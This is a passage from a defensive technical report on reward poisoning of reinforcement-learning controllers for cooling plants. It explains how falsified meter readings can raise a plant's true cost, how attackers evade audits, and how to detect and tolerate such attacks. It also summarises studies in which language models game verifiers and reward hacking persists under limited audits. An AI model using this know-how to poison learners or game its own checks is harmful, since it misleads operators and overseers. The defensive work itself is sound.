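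An attacker may succeed with less access. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh designed attacks for someone who does not know the learning algorithm and may not fully know the environment. By corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, they made standard learners adopt policies that performed badly. They studied reinforcement learning in general, not energy systems.

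### A filter tested against reversed rewards

Tashman and Cherkaoui tested a defence in their other radio study, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*. The reflecting panel in this study can also amplify signals when it has collected enough energy from a radio beacon. The reward is again the data rate, minus a small penalty for amplifying with too little energy. The attack results cover only the data rate.

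The filter first collects ten rewards before any attack begins and calculates their mean and standard deviation. It then limits each new reward to the range −2 to 2. If the limited reward lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, the filter discards the record of that step. It updates the mean and standard deviation using only the rewards it accepts.

The attacker reversed the sign of the reward whenever the learner was doing well, and the learner settled on a poor policy when it had no filter. Adding the filter made the data rate higher and steadier, and a strict limit of one standard deviation removed false rewards without visibly slowing normal learning. The researchers say the filter needs very little computation and is easy to add to an existing learner.

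Reversed rewards are easy to catch. If untampered rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the filter allows two standard deviations, it accepts anything from 0.9 to 2.1. A reversed reward of −1.5 is far outside that range, but a reward shrunk by 30%, to 1.05, passes. The same study found that shrinking rewards held back learning more than reversing them when the attacker interfered only at very high performance. Tashman and Cherkaoui expect the filter to cope with steady biases, spikes and other kinds of tampering, but they tested it only on reversal.

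A strict filter can also discard unpoisoned data. If unpoisoned rewards followed a bell curve, a limit of one standard deviation would remove 32% of them. The standard deviation of the remaining rewards would be 54% of the original, so the accepted range could keep narrowing at each update. The published curves show no sign of harm from this, but a cooling plant's costs change with the seasons, and a strict filter might reject the true costs of the first hot week.

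The clean start is also a difficulty, because ten rewards at five-minute intervals cover only 50 minutes of operation, which is too short to represent a plant's normal range. An operator would need a much longer period and would have to know that nobody was tampering during it.

### Reported and true energy cost in these experiments

None of these studies measured a controller whose reported energy cost fell while its true cost rose, and none reports an attack on a working plant. Most report worse performance, such as unstable voltage, poor temperature control or a lower data rate, which an operator would have some chance of noticing if the instruments had not been tampered with.

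Gunn and colleagues came closest on cost, because their prosumers did pay more, but the pricing agent did not appear to do better than before. It learned slowly or lost money. In Broda-Milian and colleagues' simulation, the attacker could forge readings including the home's net consumption, so a display fed by those readings might have hidden the extra power use. The researchers measured the increase itself and did not compare it with what such a display would have shown.

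An experiment on this pattern would have to record two costs, one based on the falsified readings and one based on the simulated energy use. It would then compare both with the costs of a controller trained on unpoisoned rewards in the same weather. Building simulators already calculate the true figure, so the experiment should not be difficult to run.

The gap may partly reflect where researchers have looked. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on machine learning in power grids and found much less work on poisoning than on attacks against trained models. They attribute this to a common assumption that training is secure. The poisoning studies were also less likely to propose a defence.

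One review describes an attack in which researchers generated falsely low meter readings that hid electricity theft from a machine-learning detector. This shows that false readings can pass an automated check, but no controller was learning from them, so they did not increase consumption.

For now, only theory and results from other fields support the claim that poisoning can lower the reported cost while raising the true one. The setpoint calculation shows how this would happen to a learner that finds the lowest reported cost. Huang and Zhu's simulated vehicle similarly settled at a point where the true cost was higher than the false formula showed. In a workshop talk on other uses of reinforcement learning, Alina Oprea presented two backdoor attacks that succeed with little poisoning while the learner's overall results stay high, so good average results do not rule out tampering.

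This evidence makes the direction of the effect credible, but its size in a real plant is unknown.

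## Auditing the controller against ground truth

The training log can't show whether a plausible reward was true, because a plant with poisoned rewards and one that has really improved can produce the same log. An operator who suspects a false reward will probably still look there first, because the log already contains every state, action and reward. It can expose crude tampering, such as impossible values or missing records.

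### Two plants with the same training record

In the setpoint example, the false meter read 96 kW after the controller had warmed the air by two degrees, while the plant drew 104 kW. Now imagine a second plant with an accurate meter, whose true power draw is 96 + (x − 2)² at x degrees above the old setpoint. The two plants give the same readings at every setpoint:

| Setpoint relative to the old one | Reading at both plants (kW) | True draw, accurate meter (kW) | True draw, false meter (kW) |
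|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| +1° | 97 | 97 | 101 |
| +2° | 96 | 96 | 104 |
| +3° | 97 | 97 | 109 |

Warmer air saves 4 kW at one plant and wastes 4 kW at the other. A program that searches only the rewards and setpoints for signs of poisoning can't tell the two plants apart, so if it raises an alarm at the poisoned plant 90% of the time, it raises one just as often at the unpoisoned plant.

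*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models trained to produce answers that a checking program, called a verifier, accepts. The paper compares a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so the training record has the same probability distribution in both cases, even if it includes every internal parameter of the model.

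The record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong, even when errors are known to exist. Moya and colleagues also proved that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers.

A small one-step learning problem illustrates the first result. In it, a single training run had different true success rates depending on which accepted answers counted as correct. A language model with about half a billion parameters was then trained to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

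These experiments used small test problems and a language model, and included no attacker or energy system. The argument about identical records still applies to a false meter, because it requires only that the learner receive the same rewards in both cases. It doesn't apply if the log also contains independent evidence. For example, an operator could use water temperatures and flows to calculate the chiller's heat balance, which would differ between the two plants unless an intruder had falsified those readings too.

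### What the energy-saving standards require

Engineers check claimed savings using a discipline called *measurement and verification*. One of its main references is the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) from the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO), a non-profit. EVO's *Annual Report 2021 to 2024* dates the current core text to March 2022.

The protocol starts from the fact that nobody can measure a saving directly, because it is energy that a site did not use. EVO instead compares consumption before and after a change:

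savings = energy before − energy after ± adjustments for changed conditions

The auditor can measure the affected equipment alone or the whole facility, or use a calibrated simulation if data are missing. EVO's *Adherence with IPMVP* requires a written plan that all parties approve, a named person who makes sure the plan is followed, and a review of the savings reports. An outside reviewer is optional but worth having when the controller's operators or vendor could have altered the data.

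The other main reference is Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. The latest edition is from 2023, and ASHRAE (2025) has since revised the guideline's title, purpose and scope. For equipment with a variable load, ASHRAE (2023) calls for enough measurements before and after the change to characterise that load.

Guideline 14 also limits the *net determination bias* of statistical models, which is the difference between the total energy a model predicts for the baseline period and the metered total. The limit is 0.5%, after ASHRAE (2024) corrected a misprint of 0.005%, which is 0.5 kW on a 100 kW plant. Because the test compares the model with the meter, a model fitted to false readings can pass it. In the setpoint example, an auditor who took every reading from the plant's own meter would certify a 4 kW saving.

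Calibration helps, but only if it covers the range of settings that the controller uses.

### Why energy audits are slow

Utility bills are the easiest independent record to obtain, but they usually arrive monthly and cover the whole site. EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, an undated draft issued for public comment, gives a rule of thumb that savings must exceed 10% of baseline consumption to stand out in monthly bills. The hidden loss in the setpoint example is 4% of the plant's consumption, but only 0.3% of a 1,300 kW site's. According to the draft, some bills also contain estimated readings, which the utility corrects after it next reads the meter.

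Weather makes the comparison harder. Auditors usually correct for it by fitting a model of daily energy use to a baseline period, often a year. They then enter the weather from after the change and compare the model's prediction with what the building used. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (Gondian and Thiery, 2026) describes this method in detail. A simple model for cooling has a constant load plus an amount for each degree above a threshold temperature.

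Suppose a plant draws 60 kW on cool days and 4 kW more for every degree above 15 °C. On a day that averages 25 °C, the model predicts 60 + 4 × 10 = 100 kW. If the plant draws 104 kW, the auditor sees a 4 kW loss. But if the model's threshold is wrong by one degree, the prediction shifts by 4 kW, and the apparent loss disappears or doubles. Gondian and Thiery note that practitioners usually choose the thresholds that fit best and ignore the uncertainty in that choice.

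Daily errors also tend to come in runs, because a heatwave or a busy period lasts several days. Gondian and Thiery discuss a 2019 test that used data from 537 commercial buildings with no known energy-saving work. The best method's 95% intervals for yearly consumption contained the true value only 71% of the time. Some buildings may have changed during the test, which would make the method look worse than it was. Their own method gave reliable intervals for simulated French homes, but an operator would still need to test it on a cooling plant.

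Other changes can look like a loss or hide one. If a tenant installs new servers, the auditor has to calculate their effect on cooling separately. The effects of unrecorded changes are wrongly counted as part of the controller's performance. The IPMVP draft therefore recommends periodic inspections of the equipment and how the site uses it.

Wear takes longest to show. A controller that starts compressors more often may save electricity for months before the repair bill arrives. The operator can count starts and running hours from the first day, and a tenfold increase will be obvious within a week. The count shows that the electricity figures leave out extra wear, though it doesn't give the cost of that wear.

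### How many days an audit needs

The length of an audit depends on the size of the difference and on how much the daily figures vary. If daily disagreements between two instruments have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n independent days has a standard error of σ/√n. A two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate requires the average to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

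n = (2.80 σ/d)²

At the false setpoint, d is the meter's error, 8 kW. If the daily difference between the meter and a reference meter has a standard deviation of 10 kW, the audit must run for (2.80 × 10/8)² ≈ 12.3 days, which rounds up to 13. If the auditor has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, the audit must run for about 15 days.

A before-and-after comparison looks for the 4 kW rise in true power. It has to use a trustworthy meter in both periods, since the false meter would show a fall. Both averages are now uncertain, which doubles the variance:

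n = 2 (2.80 σ/d)² on each side

With a standard deviation of 15 kW in daily power, this gives 221 days of data on each side of the change. Even if the operator already has good records from before the change, the poisoned policy will run for 221 days before the comparison is complete.

The table also shows the weaker attack, which has half the bias per degree. The meter is then off by 2 kW and the plant wastes 1 kW.

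| Audit | Difference to find (kW) | Daily standard deviation (kW) | Days needed | Extra energy used meanwhile (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference meter | 8 | 10 | 13 | 1,250 |
| Before and after | 4 | 15 | 221 on each side | 21,200 |
| Reference meter, weaker attack | 2 | 10 | 197 | 4,700 |
| Before and after, weaker attack | 1 | 15 | 3,532 on each side | 84,800 |

The weaker attack wastes more energy in total before the audit detects it, because detection time rises faster than the daily loss falls. The before-and-after comparison would take almost ten years on each side, so in practice it would never detect this attack.

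Better instruments shorten the audit. A disagreement of 10 kW might be typical if the auditor has to subtract other loads from the utility's meter. A second power meter on the same circuit might differ by only 2 kW from day to day, so one day would be enough to find the 8 kW error and eight days would be enough to find the 2 kW error. Correcting for weather also shortens the before-and-after comparison. If it halves the daily variation to 7.5 kW, detecting the 4 kW loss takes 56 days on each side, not counting the uncertainty in the weather model.

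All these figures assume that one day's result doesn't depend on the last. Correlated days carry less information, and RMI (2017), a US energy research institute, notes that they increase the uncertainty of a savings estimate. If the correlation between neighbouring days is ρ and fades steadily with distance, the required number of days grows by a factor of about

(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the reference-meter audit takes about 37 days and the before-and-after comparison about 660 days on each side. The extra energy also triples, to about 3,600 kWh for the audit and 63,000 kWh for the comparison.

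The operator should also decide in advance how many days to include. Testing the data repeatedly and stopping at the first alarm raises the false-alarm rate, from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests. Statistical methods for repeated testing can correct this, but they require somewhat more data. Even then, with 80% power, one audit in five would miss an error of exactly the planned size.

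### Timing and access

The reference instrument and its data storage should be independent of the plant's controls. Ideally, the instrument stays in place permanently, so that an intruder has no unmonitored period between audits and the data already exist when someone becomes suspicious.

Portable instruments are cheaper, but if audits follow a regular schedule, an attacker can report true readings on audit days. Random dates prevent this if the operator keeps the schedule off the plant's network. Suppose the operator has a one-in-twenty chance of auditing on any given day and uses an instrument precise enough to expose the error in a day. An attacker who falsifies readings every day has a 49% chance of avoiding an audit for two weeks, but only a 5% chance for 60 days.

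Random dates won't help if the intruder can see the technician's visit in the maintenance system. The person who chooses the dates should therefore not be able to edit the reward.

### Measuring the whole objective

A reference meter on the cooling plant can confirm how much energy the cooling uses, but it can't show whether the controller has shifted energy use or other burdens elsewhere. The audit also needs the servers' total electricity use and inlet temperatures, and measures of service quality and equipment wear. Under the IPMVP draft, the auditor should estimate energy effects outside the measured area, called *interactive effects*, or show that they are small.

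*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) shows that trials in a few zones of an ordinary building can greatly exaggerate savings if they ignore heat from neighbouring zones. For example, a controller that lowers the heating on one floor appears to save more energy than it does, because heat flows in from the floors above and below and raises their heating bills. The paper proposes a method that corrects for this heat using temperature measurements from the zones.

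A wider boundary captures more of the cost but adds noise. If a whole site's power varied by 40 kW from day to day, comparing totals would take about 1,570 days on each side of the comparison to find a 4 kW loss. Separate meters for cooling and servers are more useful, because the auditor can compare server power at similar computing loads and test whether it rises with air temperature.

The audit also has to cover the conditions that the current policy creates. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines attempts to remove one known flaw from a language model's reward. In the paper's experiment, a penalty for long answers shortened them as intended, but the model also expressed too much confidence and answered open factual questions less accurately.

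Researchers proved that scores on a fixed set of examples cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the scorer knows the true reward for every example. A model retrained on the corrected reward produces different answers from those in the fixed set, so the set may not contain the new fault. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included the evidence needed to rule this out. They also showed that measuring several properties of the retrained model's own answers can distinguish the two outcomes.

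A plant operator could make the same mistake after repairing a reward. Suppose the operator adds server power to the formula and finds that the new reward matches true costs throughout last year's log. The retrained controller might then save electricity by starting compressors much more often than they were started last year. The operator can't see this problem in the old log and has to count the starts while the new policy is running.

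### Returning to abandoned settings

Measurements at the current setting will not reveal an attack that inflated the reported cost of better settings, such as the earlier one that reported a 100 kW setting as 105 kW.

The audit therefore has to return the plant to settings that the controller no longer uses, with the reference meter running. If the attacker still reports 105 kW, the two meters differ by 5 kW. Detecting this takes 32 days at the old setting if the daily difference between the meters has a standard deviation of 10 kW, or two days if it is 2 kW.

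An attacker who notices the trial could report the true 100 kW to avoid a mismatch with the meter. But the controller's records would then show that the abandoned setting is cheaper, and a controller that is still learning would start to return to it.

Some of these trials add no cost, because a controller that still explores will occasionally choose the abandoned setting, and a permanent reference meter will record the results. The settings used just before the controller's behaviour changed are good candidates for planned trials, as are those of the conventional controller it replaced. The plant has already run safely at these settings, but the operator should still check that they suit the current weather and load.

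### Switching between two controllers

The operator can test whether the learned policy actually costs more than the conventional one by alternating between them. The IPMVP draft allows such on/off tests and gives changes in control logic as an example. It calls for periods long enough to reach stable operation, repeated in different seasons if necessary.

Switching between controllers reduces the effect of slow changes in weather, because neighbouring days tend to be similar. Suppose the operator runs each controller for one day of every pair, in random order. If daily power has a standard deviation of 15 kW and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, the difference within a pair also has a standard deviation of 15 kW. Detecting a 4 kW loss then takes 111 pairs, or 222 days, whereas a before-and-after comparison needs about 660 days on each side. The poisoned policy runs for half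 of the 222-day test and wastes about 10,700 kWh.

*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested random switching on two years of hourly data from 639 commercial buildings. The method typically needed 36 weeks instead of 104 and estimated savings more accurately, with a median improvement of 74%. It also came much closer to the true savings when a building's use changed during the test. The researchers calculated the effect of a different chilled-water temperature and added it to the data, so no building actually switched controllers.

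In a real plant, one day's setting can affect the next day's energy use. For example, if one controller fills a tank with cold water at night, the other uses less energy in the morning. The operator can discard the first hours after each switch or use longer periods, but either option reduces the number of useful comparisons.

Many trials divide time into equal blocks and choose a treatment at random for each. In *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, Hu (2026) instead varied how long each treatment runs, with a chance of switching that depends on how long the current run has lasted. Over long trials, this made the worst-case mean squared error at least 32% lower than with random treatments in equal blocks. Random run lengths should also be harder for an intruder to predict, although Hu did not study security.

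A short trial may have too few blocks to show a statistically significant loss. A *randomisation test* compares the observed difference with the differences that would result from every other way of assigning the controllers to the blocks. Six blocks, three for each controller, can be assigned in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 10%, and the trial can't meet a 5% standard however large the loss. Eight blocks, four for each controller, can be assigned in 70 ways, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 2.9%.

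*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) develops a version of the randomization test that remains valid with few blocks when effects persist from one period to the next. It also provides a test for whether future assignments affect current results. In a plant, an intruder who had seen the schedule and changed the readings shortly before each switch could produce such an effect. The test would not detect an intruder who reacted only after the switch.

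All of these trials need the independent meter. With the false meter from the setpoint example, even a perfectly randomised trial would show a 4 kW saving for the poisoned policy.

### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Trials and portable measurements cost money, so the operator has to decide which rewards to verify. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for bandits, which are one-step learners like AGFT. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward to any value in the allowed range. At any step, the learner can request a verified reward that the attacker has not changed.

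They proved that, over T decisions, a number of checks proportional to log T is enough to return the learner's losses to their normal growth rate, however much the attacker tampers. No learner can achieve this with a slower-growing number of checks. Log T rises by only half between 10,000 and a million decisions, but the constant multiplying it can be large because settings with similar costs take many verified readings to tell apart, as in the detection-time calculation.

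The result is less favourable if the operator fixes the maximum number of checks in advance. If that limit grows more slowly than T, the learner cannot fully recover from an attacker who can tamper without limit. Rangi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee against an attacker whose changes total at most C and who must choose each change before seeing the learner's action. With B checks, the learner's loss is at most the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 10,000 decisions and 100 checks, T/√B is 1,000, and 400 checks halve it to 500. If C is 300, neither number of checks improves the guarantee.

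The paper's simplest attack reports a reward of zero for every action except the target, so checks are needed when the learner tries something else. A standard algorithm called UCB, which favours actions it has tried less often, never stops trying any of them. In 100,000 decisions among four settings, it tries each at least 11 times even if every reward is false. At one decision every five minutes, 100,000 decisions take almost a year, so an audit that samples them at random could easily miss all 11 trials of a setting.

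Two studies from 2026 tested limited audits on language models. When Moya and colleagues audited every accepted answer in the digit task and corrected the training accordingly, the model answered 97.2% of test prompts correctly. When they audited only a random quarter of accepted answers, it still answered 95.2% correctly.

Random audits did worse in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote 16 answers to each programming problem. A quick check approved some answers that a more thorough check would have rejected, and the researchers could run the thorough check on about a third of the approved answers. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards for the other answers to the same problem, so a wrong answer that passes has the most influence when few others pass. Its influence on training is 3.75 in the method's units if it is the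 only one of the 16 to pass, and 0.56 if it is one of 12 that pass.

Li and colleagues therefore audited the groups with the fewest approved answers first, which reduced cheating to almost zero within about ten training steps. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing approved answers at random left cheating in 46–56% of answers late in training and used about twice as many checks.

The penalty for a caught answer mattered as much as the choice of groups to audit. An approved answer received a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure received 0.5. Auditing the groups with the fewest approvals was no better than auditing random groups when a caught answer also received 0.5, but it removed the cheating when a caught answer received −2.5. That penalty put a caught answer as far below an ordinary failure as an approved answer was above it.

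Random audits probably gave different results because the tasks differed and because the audit results were used differently in training. In another task, Li and colleagues also reduced cheating with random audits by giving each caught error more weight, to account for the errors they had not checked. The final models were less accurate than those trained with targeted audits.

For an energy controller, these experiments suggest checking the readings that most influence the policy, such as the first unusually cheap hours at a new setting. However, both studies assume that the initial check never rejects a correct answer, so they audit only approved answers. An attacker can violate this assumption by making good settings look expensive. An operator who copied either method would check the low-cost readings and miss the false high-cost readings that led the controller to abandon a setting,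 so part of the audit budget has to go to high-cost readings.

Some checks should still be random. If the operator verifies only suspicious readings, the share found to be false will overstate the error rate of the whole log, and the checks will miss any attack that doesn't look suspicious.

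## Training methods that tolerate corrupted rewards

An operator who can verify only some rewards will still train the controller on false ones. Several training methods limit the harm without identifying the false rewards. Some of them need clean data, which verified readings from an audit can provide. Each method depends on an assumption about the attacker, such as a limit on the total tampering or on the number of captured sites, and fails when that assumption is wrong. Most of the methods also have drawbacks even when nobody is tampering.

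### Planning against a known form of attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards needed for a target policy to beat every alternative by a margin ε. They measure the change by Euclidean distance, as Huang and Zhu did.

Such an economical attacker leaves a trace. A rival policy that the attacker had to push down ends up exactly ε behind the target, because pushing it further would waste effort. The learner can therefore work out which true rewards could lie behind the poisoned rewards R̂, and choose the policy with the best guaranteed score:

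maximise over policies π: the lowest score of π under any R that the attack would turn into R̂

The score is the discounted total reward, scaled to read as an average per step.

Three setpoints in the earlier table truly draw 100, 101 and 104 kW. The attacker wants the controller to choose the third, +2°, with a margin of 1 kW. The smallest change that does this raises the first two readings by 2 and 1 kW and lowers the third by 3 kW.

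| Setpoint | True draw (kW) | Poisoned reading (kW) | Share of time under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 102 | 1/3 |
| +1° | 101 | 102 | 1/3 |
| +2° | 104 | 101 | 1/3 |

An ordinary learner chooses +2°. The defended learner notices that both rivals trail by exactly 1 kW, so the attacker may have raised their readings by unknown amounts a and b. In that case the attacker also lowered the reading at +2° by a + b. The possible true draws are 102 − a, 102 − b and 101 + a + b, where a and b are zero or more. If the controller spends shares p₀, p₁ and p₂ of its time at the three setpoints, its true average draw is

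102p₀ + 102p₁ + 101p₂ + a(p₂ − p₀) + b(p₂ − p₁)

If p₂ were larger than p₀, increasing a could raise this cost without limit, so the learner must keep p₂ no larger than either p₀ or p₁. Within those limits, equal shares give the lowest guaranteed cost, 101.67 kW. The true average is also 101.67 kW, which cuts the excess over the best setpoint from 4 kW to 1.67 kW. Staying at 0° would have used less power, but the learner could guarantee no better than 102 kW there because it doesn't know a.

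With many states, the same reasoning gives a linear program with one constraint for each rival exactly ε behind, which standard software solves quickly. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's true score is never lower than its poisoned score. They also showed that the defence is guaranteed to remove much of the loss if actions have little effect on later states and the policy's poisoned score is close to that of the attacker's target policy. If actions have large effects, the defended policy can be worse than the attacker's target.

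The defence wastes energy when the readings are uncorrupted. If the three setpoints really drew 102, 102 and 101 kW, equal shares would waste 0.67 kW. The learner can avoid this by assuming that no attacker would use a margin as large as 1 kW, but then an attacker who does use 1 kW gets the policy they wanted. An attacker who knows the assumed limit can exceed it. Raising the margin from 1 to 2 kW increases the size of the attack by only about a fifth, from 3.74 to 4.55 kW.

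The guarantee also fails if the attacker changes the rewards more than the training method assumes. The tilted meter in the setpoint example reads 100, 97 and 96 kW at these three setpoints. A learner that allows for a margin of 1 kW would divide its time between +1° and +2° and calculate a maximum draw of 96.5 kW, but the plant would draw 102.5 kW.

Tests of the method used small simulated problems with 4, 9 and 18 states. In the four-state problem, the best policy scored 0.34 and the defended policy 0.03. The undefended policy apparently scored −0.42, although the caption links that figure to the poisoned rewards. Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence because it hid the exact ties. A looser definition of a tie helped, but could lower the score when there was no noise. On a plant whose heat balance is usually off by 16 kW, a tie at 1 kW would show up only after heavy averaging.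 The learner also needs an accurate model of how the plant responds to every action.

### When the total tampering is limited

Other learners need no theory of what the attacker wants. They assume only a limit on the total corruption C, which is the difference between the false and the true reward, added up over all decisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the typical guarantee over T decisions is

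regret ≤ √T + C

In this limit on the lost reward, or regret, √T is the ordinary loss from learning with noisy rewards, and C is the most that the tampering can add. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that researchers reached a limit of this form in 2022 for problems with many states. Over K episodes, the regret is about √K plus the corruption of the rewards and of the environment's responses. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can do better in general.

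If an intruder has access to the setpoint plant for one day and shifts all 288 five-minute readings by 8 kW, C is 2,304 kW summed over the steps, or 192 kWh. The attack can then waste at most a constant multiple of that, however many years the controller runs afterwards. An intruder who keeps access adds 8 kW to C at every step. The bound then allows an average loss of 8 kW, twice the 4 kW that the tilted meter actually wastes, so it provides no useful guarantee against a small permanent bias.

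This protection requires extra exploration. In the earlier attack on a good setting, the attacker reported 105 kW instead of 100 kW whenever the controller tried it. If a learner abandons a setting after 20 bad results, the attacker can mislead it with a total change of 100 kW. To withstand a total of 2,304 kW, the learner would have to try the apparently bad setting more than 460 times. If the setting really is bad, all of those trials waste energy. The operator therefore loses the protection if the allowance for C is too low and wastes energy on needless trials if it is too high. Some plants may need less protection because, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed, certain harmful policies require large reward changes to induce even in an ordinary learner.

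The most recent work narrows the gap between what learners achieve and what is possible. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) considers one-step learners that describe each action by d features, and an attacker who sees the action before changing the reward. Standard algorithms for this problem divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, to make up for actions they rarely try. If the learner tries an action 1% of the time, a false kilowatt then counts as 100. The new algorithm uses an estimate that avoids this amplification. For A possible actions, its regret is about

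√(dT log A) + dC

which matches the lower bound of dC, apart from logarithms. The learner has to know C in advance.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound of about U + √(UC) for problems with many states, where U depends on the size of the problem and on the gap between good and bad actions. This bound grows more slowly with C: if U is 100 and C is 10,000, √(UC) is only 1,000. But U contains the fourth power of the number of states. With ten states, three actions and twelve decisions per episode, U exceeds 30 million over 10,000 episodes, even for the largest possible gap. A learner that can lose at most 1 per decision could lose no more than 120,000 over those episodes, so the bound gives no protection at that scale. Results of this form also usually count regret in the altered rewards. An operator with a false meter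 cares about the true loss, which can be larger by an amount proportional to C.

### When false readings are random and rare

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, assume that at each step a false reward of any value replaces the true one with probability ε. Their algorithm filters the rewards it receives. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) used the same kind of filter for a simpler learner that sees every state and action at every step.

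The learner keeps the past rewards for each state and action and computes a *trimmed mean*, an average that limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose a setting has 1,000 readings, of which 990 are near 104 kW and ten are zero. The ordinary average falls to about 103 kW. The trimmed mean sorts half of the readings to find a low and a high cut-off. In the other half, it moves every value outside the cut-offs to the nearer one, then takes the average. A zero then counts as roughly 102 kW and barely changes the result. The learner also rejects any estimate outside a range that narrows as data accumulate.

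The error in the learned values shrinks as 1/√T until it reaches a floor proportional to √ε. Maity and Mitra proved that no learner can remove this floor.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) improves the method by collecting readings in batches and updating the values once per batch, which also protects against false records of the next state. When only the rewards are false, batching also stops the guarantee from weakening if the learner rarely tries some setting, as it did in the earlier version.

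For a single average, the remaining error is at most a constant times σ√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of the uncorrupted readings. With σ at 16 kW and ε at 1%, σ√ε is 1.6 kW. If the operator knows that uncorrupted readings always lie within a 40 kW range, the error is proportional to the product of ε and that range, which is 0.4 kW. A trustworthy limit on the plant's power draw therefore helps reduce the error.

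The learner must be given ε, and it tolerates only a small share of corrupted readings. In the 2026 version, the cut-offs lie a fraction of at least 12ε from each end of the sorted readings, so they cross once ε reaches about 4%. With ε at 1% and 95% confidence, the formulas require more than 2,000 readings for each setting in each state, or about a week of continuous operation. These constants come from a proof and may be stricter than necessary in practice.

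Trimming also distorts uncorrupted data. With ε at 1%, it lowers at least the top 12% of costs to the cut-off. If 2% of hours cost ten times the normal amount and the state does not include the price, the true average is 1.18 times the normal cost, but the trimmed mean is about 1.00, so the controller would learn to ignore price spikes.

The method fails when the attacker chooses which readings to falsify. If the controller tries the good setting in 1% of its decisions, an attacker can falsify every reading of that setting while altering only 1% of the total, which leaves the filter with no true reading of it. The method also fails with a tilted meter for the same reason, since all the readings at a setpoint carry the same error. The reward filter that Tashman and Cherkaoui tested on a radio controller shares this weakness because it also looks for unusual values.

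A frozen policy that takes recent rewards as input, like the one Ali and colleagues built, needs protection during operation as well as during training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies this kind of learner when an attacker falsifies a fraction ε of the rewards after training.

### Learning from a corrupted log

When a controller learns from stored data, the attacker can choose the most useful records to change. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows false rewards and false next states in a fraction ε of the records. It also assumes *coverage*, meaning that every action has a positive probability of appearing in every state.

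Coverage matters because the attacker can put all the false records in one place. If a setting makes up a share p of the log, up to ε/p of its records can be false, and its average can shift by

(ε/p) × (largest change to one record)

In the earlier log of 10,000 records, only 1,000 came from the bad setting. An attacker who is allowed to change 1% of the log can falsify 100 of those, or one in ten. Lowering each falsified record by just over 40 kW makes the bad setting look better than the good one. If the log had held only 100 records of the bad setting, the attacker could have falsified all of them, and no method of averaging would have helped.

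A plausibility limit on each reading blocks changes of 40 kW, so the most useful preparation is to log enough data at every setting the controller might choose. Collecting this data uses extra energy even when there is no attack. The learner may also have to avoid settings with little data and so miss real savings.

*ADG* (2025) describes a method that repairs the log before training. It restores altered records with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from data. The main tests corrupted 30% of the data for simulated robots. Further tests kept only 10% or 1% of the original records, because corruption does more damage when data are scarce. A diffusion model can detect a record that doesn't fit the others, but it would probably learn a steady meter bias as part of the normal pattern.

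*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) studies problems in which only a few of many variables matter, which may be true of a plant with 80 sensors. It contains proofs but no experiments.

### Combining many sites

A vendor that trains one controller for many buildings can use the honest sites to limit the influence of a hostile one. In federated learning, each site sends the vendor's server a proposed change to the shared policy. The server can take the median of the proposals instead of the mean. If four sites send proposals to raise a setpoint by 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 units and a hostile site sends one to lower it by 40, the mean is −5.6 and the median is 2.9.

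Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that a few sites with poisoned observations could degrade the shared policy. They suggest giving more weight to sites whose policies perform well. For an energy controller, that performance would have to be measured by a meter the attacker can't reach, or a falsely low reading could increase a poisoned site's weight.

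Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that medians and similar rules are not enough to stop hostile sites. A real policy has thousands of parameters, and hostile sites can choose proposals that make the combined change harmful without looking extreme. In a simulated landing task, the policy trained with the median rule scored 219.3 when all sites were honest and −33.3 under this attack.

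Their defence adds a vote:

1. The server divides the sites into separate groups, using a code calculated from each site's identity.
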